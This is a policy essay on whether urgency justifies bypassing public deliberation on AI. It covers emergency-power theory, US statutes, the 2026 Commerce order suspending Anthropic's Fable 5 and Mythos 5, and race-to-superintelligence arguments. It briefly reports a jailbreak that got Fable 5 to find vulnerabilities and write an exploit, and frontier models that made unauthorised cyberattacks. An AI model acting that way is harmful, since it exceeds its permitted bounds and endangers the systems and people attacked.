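# Is There Time for Democracy? Urgency Arguments for Bypassing Public Deliberation on AI

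## The argument that there is no time to deliberate

People who make urgency arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) claim that AI will cause harm before ordinary democratic deliberation can finish, and that this justifies shortening or skipping it. Deliberation is public reasoning among citizens or their representatives before a binding decision. In most democracies it involves committee hearings, consultations on draft rules, debate in a legislature and a vote. A shortcut is any way of deciding that leaves out legislation, consultation or public participation that the rules would normally require.

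Governments have long argued that wars and epidemics leave no time to deliberate. The AI case is odd because many of the warnings come from the people building the technology. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, a news story from December 2026, describes frontier models (the most capable ones) that had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and industry leaders who were urging the US Congress to intervene. Most people who raise such alarms want legislators to act faster, but others want someone else to decide, and their argument needs careful explanation.

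### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument for a shortcut has five premises:

1. Speed: AI capability grows faster than legislatures and consultations can respond.
2. Stakes: the harm that threatens is grave and hard to reverse.
3. Capacity: a smaller body can act in time.
4. Competence: that body will decide well enough.
5. Reversibility: the public can undo the shortcut later.

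The conclusion is that the smaller body should decide now. Opponents tend to reject only one or two of the premises, so two people who both oppose bypassing public deliberation may agree on very little else.

Legal scholars call the speed premise the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as the problem "where the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". In an earlier chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011), he argued that the gap was widening because technologies were accelerating while legislatures were gridlocked and agencies struggled to revise their rules, leaving some problems under obsolete law and others under none. For AI, the usual example is the European Union's AI Act,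 which took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*. Specialists who favour public participation often doubt that it can keep up. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Policy Delphi, a survey method that looks for experts' disagreements about policy. The experts strongly supported citizen participation in AI governance but rated it among the least probable outcomes at the current pace of development.

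The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, though writers often mention the two together. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, stated it in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). A parliament that could legislate overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would know just as little about the harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

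People who cite Collingridge in support of haste use only part of his argument. He said that technology is easy to control early, but according to Genus and Stirling, he also wanted decisions that people could easily correct, several technical options open at once, and less deference to experts. These views fit poorly with any proposal for a single drastic step by a small expert body.

Dickinson (2026), a legal scholar, rejects the whole framing in *Law Proofing the Future*. He accepts that lawmaking is slow and that the pacing problem pushes legislators towards either "reckless action" or "paralysis", but he denies that fast technology needs fast new law. He argues that courts can apply the general law of fraud, negligence and contract to new cases as they come. His objection applies to hurried legislation as much as to emergency decrees. It is weakest where the urgency argument is strongest,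 because courts compensate people after an injury, and some of the injuries in question would leave no one able to sue.

Another objection to the speed premise is that it treats the pace of AI as fixed and the procedure as the only thing anyone can adjust, whereas advocates of a slowdown would adjust the pace. Talk of the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma has an air of technological determinism, according to the Technology Liberation Front's *The pacing problem, the Collingridge dilemma, technological determinism* (2018).

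Slow law matters little when society can clean up afterwards, as it has in many fields. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on environmental and safety regulation, describes how Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up later. But it adds that this approach works only if nature is forgiving, with no sudden collapses or irreversible changes. The argument therefore depends more on the stakes premise than its place in the list suggests. The article also finds that societies manage risks worst when the underlying technological capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined, which describes general-purpose AI fairly well.

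*No, Senator Sanders, There's Not an AI National Emergency*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, directly disputes the stakes premise. It recalls earlier scares over the Y2K computer bug and the 2019 release of GPT-2, a language model that now looks basic, and warns that false alarms will undermine credibility when a real emergency comes. A run of false alarms is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, though not to zero, and the commentary grants that a widespread AI-enabled cyberattack could be a true emergency.

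A more practical doubt is whether the bodies meant to act quickly have the capacity to do so. Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024) defends federal agencies as the quick and expert first line of defence, then explains why they may be unable to act. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency regulates a question of vast importance, and in *Loper Bright* (2024) it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of vague statutes. The Centre for Future Generations notes that companies build most frontier AI outside the EU, so a fast European body might be unable to control much of it.

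Collingridge's work also counts against the argument from competence, because he thought commissioned experts tended to be too optimistic, too technical and too close to the large organisations that paid them. Genus and Stirling retell his "Kehoe problem", in which the findings of one leading authority on environmental lead led to an incorrect exposure limit in the 1930s. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, made a similar objection about companies in December 2026, when she said the conduct of Nvidia's chief executive showed why he "cannot be trusted" to police his own business.

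On reversibility, the Cato commentary quotes the novelist Robert Heinlein: "There is nothing as permanent as a temporary emergency." Defenders of shortcuts respond by proposing sunset clauses, which end a power on a set date unless someone renews it. But ending the power doesn't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or take away a market position that a company won in the meantime.

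Other opponents could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion. They object that bypassing public deliberation is illegitimate, because people who must live under a decision have a right to take part in making it.

### Five kinds of shortcut

The most familiar kind is executive emergency action, in which a president or governor declares a crisis and uses the extra authority that a constitution or statute grants for it. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* describes the emergency statutes of American states. Legislators wrote many of these statutes with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but the definitions often cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After a declaration, many let the governor suspend regulatory statutes, restrict movement and commandeer private property. The essay does not rule out using such powers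 in a real AI emergency, but it recommends that legislators set their trigger, scope and duration beforehand.

Delegating decisions to experts can, at the extreme, become technocracy, which is rule by people who are chosen for their expertise and don't answer to voters for the decision. Much delegation is far from that extreme. An agency that applies a statute and takes public comments on its draft rule has not bypassed public deliberation, and the dispute in *West Virginia v. EPA* was over how much authority a statute gave the agency.

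Relying on agreement among developers leaves companies to set the rules. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, and WPXI reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". This can also happen without an accord. Brookings argues that when courts strip agencies of authority, front-line decisions about AI pass to the firms by default.

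In a unilateral act, a single actor, usually one AI project, takes drastic action. Advocates call this a pivotal act when the aim is to stop anyone from ever building a catastrophic AI. Such an act succeeds only if its effects last, so its defenders cannot rely on the reversibility premise.

Suspending existing rules, by contrast, removes constraints on AI. Its supporters usually fear the effects of delay, such as a rival country getting ahead. One way to do it is through a governor's power to suspend regulatory statutes. Repeal by an ordinary legislative vote is not a shortcut, even if it is rushed or unwise.

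### Deciding faster and deciding without the public

On 2 December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told the US Senate that AI was a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) notes in its headline that only the president can declare one, but Sanders was not claiming that power. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that he wanted a bill to create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, halt advanced development until regulators had set safety requirements, and ban superintelligence (AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions). He asked Congress to pass the bill, so even these drastic measures would become law only after both chambers had debated and adopted them.

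Much of the literature that uses the words "emergency" or "closing window" takes this form. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) writes that the AI emergency "is upon us" and calls for faster democratic control. The Centre for Future Generations concludes from its own warnings that governments need more technical expertise, more agile policymaking and better foresight. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) wants Congress to quickly set up a bipartisan commission, modelled on those that followed the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission would define solutions while Congress weighed its legislative options. It helps to ask of any proposal who makes the binding decision and whether the public or its representatives could have stopped it beforehand.

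Some proposals could count as either speeding up public consultation or bypassing it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) holds that deliberation is inherently slow, because people need time to understand one another and change their minds, and that compressing it loses the changes of mind that make it valuable. If that is right, a fast enough consultation barely differs from no consultation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes AI agents that act as democratic representatives and extrapolate what citizens would approve, without polling them at the time. It is hard to say whether citizens have decided anything in such a system, and the paper leaves open how the agents would stay legitimate at speeds that rule out human oversight.

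### A simple test

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that the harm arrives before deliberation ends, and L the loss if it does. Let s be the chance that the shortcut produces a lasting wrong decision, d the same chance for deliberation, and M the loss from such a decision. Suppose, generously, that the shortcut prevents the harm for certain. Its expected loss is then sM. The expected loss from deliberating is pL + dM. The shortcut does better when

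pL > (s − d)M.

The left side is the price of waiting, and the right side is the price of the extra mistakes that come with haste.

Now some invented numbers. Say the harm has a 1% chance of arriving in any month and deliberation takes 12 months. The chance of getting through the year unharmed is 0.99 to the twelfth power, about 89%, so p is about 11%. Let the shortcut go wrong 30% of the time and deliberation 15%. The shortcut wins only if M is below about 0.76 L, that is, if a lasting wrong decision would cost less than roughly three quarters of what the harm would. If a botched shortcut would be as bad as the disaster, the shortcut loses. The result moves a good deal with the inputs:

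| Chance of harm per month | Months of deliberation | s | d | Shortcut wins if M is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 30% | 15% | 0.76 L |
| 3% | 12 | 30% | 15% | 2.04 L |
| 0.1% | 12 | 30% | 15% | 0.08 L |
| 1% | 3 | 30% | 15% | 0.20 L |
| 1% | 3 | 30% | 20% | 0.30 L |

When M equals L, a threefold change in the monthly risk is enough to reverse the conclusion, and forecasters of AI disagree by far more than a factor of three.

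Shortening deliberation matters just as much. Suppose a public procedure takes three months and has an error rate of 20%, compared with 15% for the year-long version. The three-month procedure has the lowest expected loss of the three options when M is between 0.30 L and about 1.68 L. Below that range the shortcut is better, and above it the year-long version is. An argument that compares the shortcut only with the slowest procedure leaves out this faster public option.

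In practice, the shortcut may not always stop the harm. If it works only half the time, the threshold in the first example falls from 0.76 L to 0.38 L. M may also differ between the two routes, since a decree with no sunset clause could be harder to undo than a statute. Deliberation's error rate isn't necessarily small either. Dickinson's example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, in which Congress, acting by the ordinary route, made a mistake that lasted for decades. Congress passed the law in 1986 to target hackers and widened it in 1996 to cover practically any internet-connected machine. Lower courts then split over whether breaking an employer's computer policy was a federal crime, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021.

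The estimates also depend on who makes them, since a body that wants the power to act has a motive to overstate p and L. Extreme stakes make this problem worse. If L is human extinction and we treat that loss as unlimited, any p above zero seems to justify any action. But a failed pivotal act or a permanent dictatorship could make M just as large, and then the comparison gives no answer.

The inequality does not account for legitimacy. If experts err as often as the public does, s equals d, the right side is zero, and the test favours the experts permanently and on every subject, given any risk of harm, however small. Few people who invoke urgency would accept that, which suggests that they too think the public's claim to decide rests on more than its error rate. The test also depends on agreement about which decisions count as wrong. Citizens disagree about how much risk to accept for the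 sake of AI's benefits, and deliberation is one way they can settle that disagreement.

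## The case for emergency powers over AI

Suppose officials learn that a newly released AI model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs banks. Attackers could use the model while a committee holds hearings, and a public hearing on the flaws would help them choose targets. A president could act the same day and in secret. Alexander Hamilton made the general argument in *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), crediting a single executive with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch". Later writers built a theory of emergency government on this argument, and in June 2026 the White House took very similar action on two AI models.

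### Rossiter, Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, gave the theory a careful form in *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948). He studied Weimar Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and used the Roman republic as his model because it could give one man enormous power for up to six months. He argued that democratic procedures suit peaceful times and that some crises would destroy a state that kept to them. He thought no sacrifice too great for democracy, "least of all the temporary sacrifice of democracy itself". In his view, the government must therefore become stronger for a while and citizens must accept fewer rights, but only to bring the old constitution back.

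He knew that emergency decrees had helped destroy the Weimar Republic, and he set eleven conditions for using such powers. The crisis must threaten the state itself. The people who wield the power may not decide when it starts or ends. Leaders must provide for its end at the outset, stay within the law, take no more power than the crisis demands, and answer afterwards for what they did. None of their measures may be permanent.

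Rossiter's conditions for ending emergency powers are hard to meet with AI. Wars end and epidemics wane, but a dangerous AI capability remains once several developers have it. Rossiter saw the same difficulty with nuclear weapons and suspected that emergency powers might become the rule in the atomic age. His theory therefore supports a short, defined intervention in AI much better than it supports standing executive control.

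Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, doubted that any list of conditions could limit emergency powers. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote at the start of *Political Theology* (1922). He argued that legal rules depend on a normal situation, and that nobody can write down in advance what a true emergency will look like or require. A constitution can at most name the person who may act, and that person then judges whether the situation is normal and therefore whether the ordinary rules apply.

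AI fits this description fairly well. Congress wrote its main emergency statutes decades before anyone worried about jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. But Schmitt's argument shows only that someone must judge, not that it must be a president. A constitution can give the judgement to a legislature, as Rossiter's rule about who may start an emergency would allow. Schmitt's argument also gives no reason to expect the judgement to be good.

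In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, law professors at Chicago and Harvard, argue that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in an emergency. They reason that information is then scarce, often secret and soon out of date, and the executive runs the agencies that gather it. Judges hear cases long after the event and know little about the threat, while legislators have to debate in public and assemble a majority. Posner and Vermeule grant that the executive will make mistakes and sometimes abuse its power. But they argue that judges and legislators cannot reliably tell the mistakes from the sound decisions at the time, so second-guessing blocks good measures along with bad ones. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that a president who escapes legal controls still faces elections, public opinion and the need to keep people's trust.

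Posner and Vermeule's argument is strong on speed but much weaker on information when the subject is AI. In a war, the state controls the spies, the satellites and the army. The developer of a frontier model holds its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that define the model), the records of how people use it and most of the test results, and officials see what the company or an outside tester shows them. Posner and Vermeule could rightly answer that judges and members of Congress see even less. That is a reason to prefer the executive's judgement to a court's, but it doesn't ensure that the executive knows enough to act well. A legislature can also remedy this gap before any crisis begins by requiring developers to report what they know.

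### What US law allows

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency but gives the president no direct power over AI developers. A declaration makes available well over a hundred powers in other statutes, and the president must name the ones he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but he can veto the resolution, so opponents in practice need two thirds of both chambers. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. The president therefore decides when an emergency starts and usually when it ends, which Rossiter's conditions forbid. For state governors, the Cato Institute proposes the opposite default, with declarations lapsing within about two weeks unless legislators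 ratify them.

Of the powers that an emergency declaration opens, those in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 matter most to a company. If the president finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, he may block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. He could therefore stop a developer from taking foreign investment, selling to foreign customers or buying from foreign suppliers. He would struggle to use the act against an American company that trains a model at home and sells it to Americans. His power over foreign transactions is also limited, because the Berman Amendment bars controls on "informational materials". A model's answers arguably are such materials, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review analysis of the June 2026 order.

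The president can use the main powers of the Defense Production Act of 1950 without declaring an emergency. He can make a company accept contracts that serve the national defence and fill them ahead of other orders. On a broad reading, he could demand a model or computing capacity for government use first. He can also direct who gets scarce materials and facilities, though to control the civilian market he must find that the goods are scarce and essential to defence. In October 2023, President Biden used the act to order developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The act is better suited to making a company produce or disclose something than to making it stop an activity.

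The table adds the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the ordinary peacetime statute that the White House turned to in June 2026.

| Statute | Declared emergency needed? | Main use against an AI developer | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | It governs the declaration | None by itself | The president; Congress, if it can overcome a veto |
| IEEPA | Yes | Block foreign investment, sales and supplies | The same, and courts if he exceeds the statute |
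| Defense Production Act | Not for its main powers | Put government orders first; demand information | The president; Congress, by repeal or by letting the act expire |
| Export Control Reform Act | No | Require a licence for foreign access | The Commerce Department; Congress, by a new law; courts, on narrow grounds |

*The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, published in The New Republic in 2023, proposes using emergency powers on AI companies. It starts from a 5% chance, taken from The Economist, that AI will exterminate humanity, and says regulators would ground whole fleets if airliners crashed that often. It calls the March 2023 open letter, which asked companies to pause, naive about the profit motive. Instead, it argues, people who issue such warnings should take them to the president, as Albert Einstein took his warning about the atomic bomb to Roosevelt.

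Under the plan, the president would declare a national emergency, even if only to determine when a pause should begin. By executive order, he would appoint government-paid, nonvoting directors to the boards of OpenAI, DeepMind and their competitors, with the right to read every internal document about AI development. The directors would report to him, and he would pass their reports to Congress. The order would expire after a year unless the president, after a review by the secretary of defense, renewed it because of concerns the directors had raised. Congress could override it at any time.

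This proposal is milder than it sounds, and it addresses the information problem directly, since the directors' main job is to find out what the companies know. But its legal basis is weak. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The essay replies that steel never threatened the existence of the state and that its directors would leave ownership in private hands. But the justices asked whether Truman had legal authority, and a product's danger does not create that authority. The essay also assumes that the Defense Production Act lets the government requisition products, although the act's original requisition power lapsed in the 1950s.

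The proposal's last argument is that in a true emergency the president could ignore the Supreme Court, as Lincoln defied Chief Justice Taney in 1861. This conflicts with Rossiter's requirement that emergency rulers obey the law and matches Schmitt's view that the sovereign may suspend the law in an emergency.

### How the White House halted Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. Anthropic had said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release without safeguards.

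Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

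Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, prompted the government's action. Its researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem on a call he had scheduled with White House officials about another matter, and they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline.

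Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and both models were offline by 10 p.m. Herrera and Nolan describe this as the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

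Lutnick acted without declaring an emergency. He sent what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security explains. This one rested on 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation about military-intelligence uses by users from listed countries such as China and Russia, and on a clause of the Export Control Reform Act that permits "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

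Both fit loosely. The regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered every foreign national, and Lutnick did not say which military-intelligence use he feared. The word "export" poses a deeper problem. Under the rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it only if this "releases" the technology. A person who types a question into Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and the Harvard Law Review analysis cites Commerce's own 2016 statement that potential access to a technology does not count as release. Commerce would likely point to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on huge numbers of another model's answers. According to the analysis, this is a stretch, because under the same rules the software that a computer runs does not count as a release, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the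 source code from it.

A litigant sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls seven days later, leaving a court little time to consider such a new question. Congress had also exempted decisions under the act from most ordinary judicial review, so a challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern. The next day David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, gave the fullest public account from the government's side. He wrote that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the risk minor and refused to fix the jailbreak, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. A source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no sign before the demand that they saw Fable 5 as a threat.

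Both may be right, since a refusal given within a 90-minute deadline still counts as a refusal. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further reason for the limits. According to a person familiar with the matter, officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised this in their talks.

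Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington that weekend, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 18 June, two members of Congress from each party asked Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the statute, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who would decide when to lift the order. They wanted answers by 26 June.

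Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on that date Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter, in which he credited the talks with "significant progress". He exempted trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence rule for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5, so it returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards. The remaining controls ended on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and the public could use Fable 5 again on 1 July.

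In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks itself, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of future models, according to Lutnick's final letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The company also promised early government access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers and computing power for their research.

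### Speed, error and information

The White House moved faster than any legislature could. Officials heard of the jailbreak on a Thursday, and the models were unavailable by Friday night. Part of that speed was luck, because Jassy already had a call scheduled. The shutdown also relied on Anthropic keeping control of the model. If the company had published the weights, Lutnick could have stopped very little. Officials and the company then took 18 days to resolve the question and restore access, although the government had acted in one day to remove it.

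Whether the order was a mistake depends on what the jailbreak let people do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and all the models it tried, at least eight, could produce the same exploit demonstration. They included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which an order to an American company cannot shut off. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the jailbreak, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test.

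A defender of the order can accept those results and point out that officials did not have them on 12 June. They had a report that someone had got past the safeguards, and the safeguards were what separated Fable 5 from a model its own maker would not give to the public. If they halted it needlessly, customers lost a product for a few weeks. If they waited and the report was as bad as it looked, attackers might reach the financial system. On those terms it is reasonable to stop first and test afterwards. The pause also left the safeguards tighter, since Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (It also blocks more harmless coding requests.)

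This is a good defence of a pause, but it fits this one badly. It would apply to every model with the same ability, as Jassy's remark to Bessent implied, yet Commerce restricted only one company. The letter as written also let any American keep using a model that officials thought unsafe, while it shut out allied cyber defenders. Officials used export law because it was available, and export law treats people differently by nationality.

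The decision also did not visibly draw on the knowledge that Posner and Vermeule credit to the executive. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said the job belonged to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He added that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

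According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the executive branch had people who could judge the danger. The emergency procedure skipped the step at which other departments would have heard from them.

The shortcut also had effects that outlasted the order. Ten days before it, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company take part, he answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had by then held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's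 request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers". The voluntary scheme, which Congress never voted on, had become hard to refuse. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the prospect of officials switching off its models at will could hurt the sale.

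Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but said it should do so under a statute with a transparent and fair process. Without taking a position on that, the four members of Congress asked what criteria and evidence Commerce had relied on, and whether it would make general rules with public comment if it meant to apply such controls to other developers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

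On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for the technology. Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator with no background in the tech industry (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

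Reports of the launch mention no new legal powers. The task force coordinates agencies and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it will also review how companies report AI breaches and hacks and how the government could respond better under its existing authorities. A defender of emergency government would want it to have much more power. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, but Congress created the Space Force by statute in 2019, with a budget and a chain of command.

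A review of existing authorities could matter a good deal, since Lutnick stopped two models using only those authorities. Better incident reporting would also ease the shortage of information that weakened the June order. Much depends on the task force's purpose. Trump told it to keep the United States in the lead, and Clayton said on the eve of the announcement that "the risk of not being first is high". Advocates of emergency executive powers over AI mostly assume that the executive will use them to restrain developers. But Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown would help Chinese firms, and a president who believes that could use the speed and secrecy of emergency powers to remove rules that constrain developers.

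## The case for winning the AI race before debating it

Trump's claim that a slowdown would help Chinese firms is a short version of an argument many people in Washington accept. They say China will keep building AI whatever Americans decide, so every month the United States spends on debate or compliance lets China catch up. In their view, Americans can debate the rules once they have won the race.

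### Johnson's refusal of an emergency session

On 11 September 2026, House Democrats led by Sam Liccardo asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to cancel the recess before the midterm elections and keep the House in session until Congress advanced AI safeguards. *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*, a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva republished, describes the bills they had in mind. These would mandate a "kill switch", require developers to evaluate frontier models and disclose more about them, and waive antitrust law so that companies could cooperate on safety. The Democrats wanted "public debate" and "thoughtful amendment" of these bills without waiting until after the recess.

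Johnson refused two days later. He said that if Congress "races in" with an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). He also rejected an emergency moratorium and proposed that the heads of the AI companies meet lawmakers to work out "the right balance" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). He then cancelled that Thursday's votes and sent members home a day early.

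His supporters also defended the delay for other reasons. Conservative Free Press' *A High Stakes AI Fight Gets Delayed* warns that rules written in the last hours before a campaign would be sloppy and hard to undo. That is a fair argument for careful deliberation, and it does not depend on competition with China.

The argument about China overlooks that a session of Congress does not slow AI labs. Only a law could do that, and the proposed laws differed greatly. Johnson's objection applies directly to Senator Sanders's bill, which sought to halt advanced development. The bills in the Democrats' letter would mostly have taken up developers' staff time, so the objection applies to them only if compliance would use up a good part of the American lead.

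### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for the race in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series. Some scholars read the series as securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. But Aschenbrenner gives reasons to think the threat is real, and each can be checked separately.

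*The Free World Must Prevail* begins with military power. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists, who might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. It might even let the leading country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

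He then argued that China could compete. Chinese firms could already make adequate, though less efficient, AI chips, and in a decade China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American laboratories to stay ahead in algorithms, but thought their security was so poor that China could steal what it lacked.

He thinks a lead also matters for safety, because a country two years ahead can pause for six months to check that it can control its systems, while a country two months ahead won't dare. He dismisses a treaty because a state that secretly broke it could gain a permanent advantage within months. He therefore thinks the United States should get well ahead, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference in return for accepting safety rules.

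Regulation has little place in this plan. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner says regulation may suit a world where AI develops slowly, but he expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. He thinks this would feel more like fighting a war, with officials making life-or-death choices from ambiguous data. He predicts that the government will be running the effort by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He presents this mainly as a forecast but also calls it the only sane option.

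Aschenbrenner does see a role for Congress, which would appropriate trillions of dollars and provide checks and balances. He also defends state control on democratic grounds, arguing that elected governments control armies and that the alternative is to let a company's chief executive command something like a nuclear arsenal. Johnson and Aschenbrenner both cite China, but Johnson would leave most decisions with the companies for now and Aschenbrenner would move them to the government, so the rivalry alone doesn't settle who should decide.

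The promise to debate afterwards is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on the winner giving up some power, and Aschenbrenner himself writes that whoever holds superintelligence will feel a "terrible temptation" to crush dissent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which also supports a national project, accepts that the race is on but warns that existing checks and balances were not designed for such concentrated power. It calls for controls like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology unchecked.

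### The Manhattan proposal and the Genesis Mission

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of mental work. It also proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top priority rating that would put their orders ahead of other customers'. The wartime Manhattan Project was secret from almost all of Congress, but the commission was asking Congress to vote. A programme that legislators had debated and funded in public would not bypass public deliberation.

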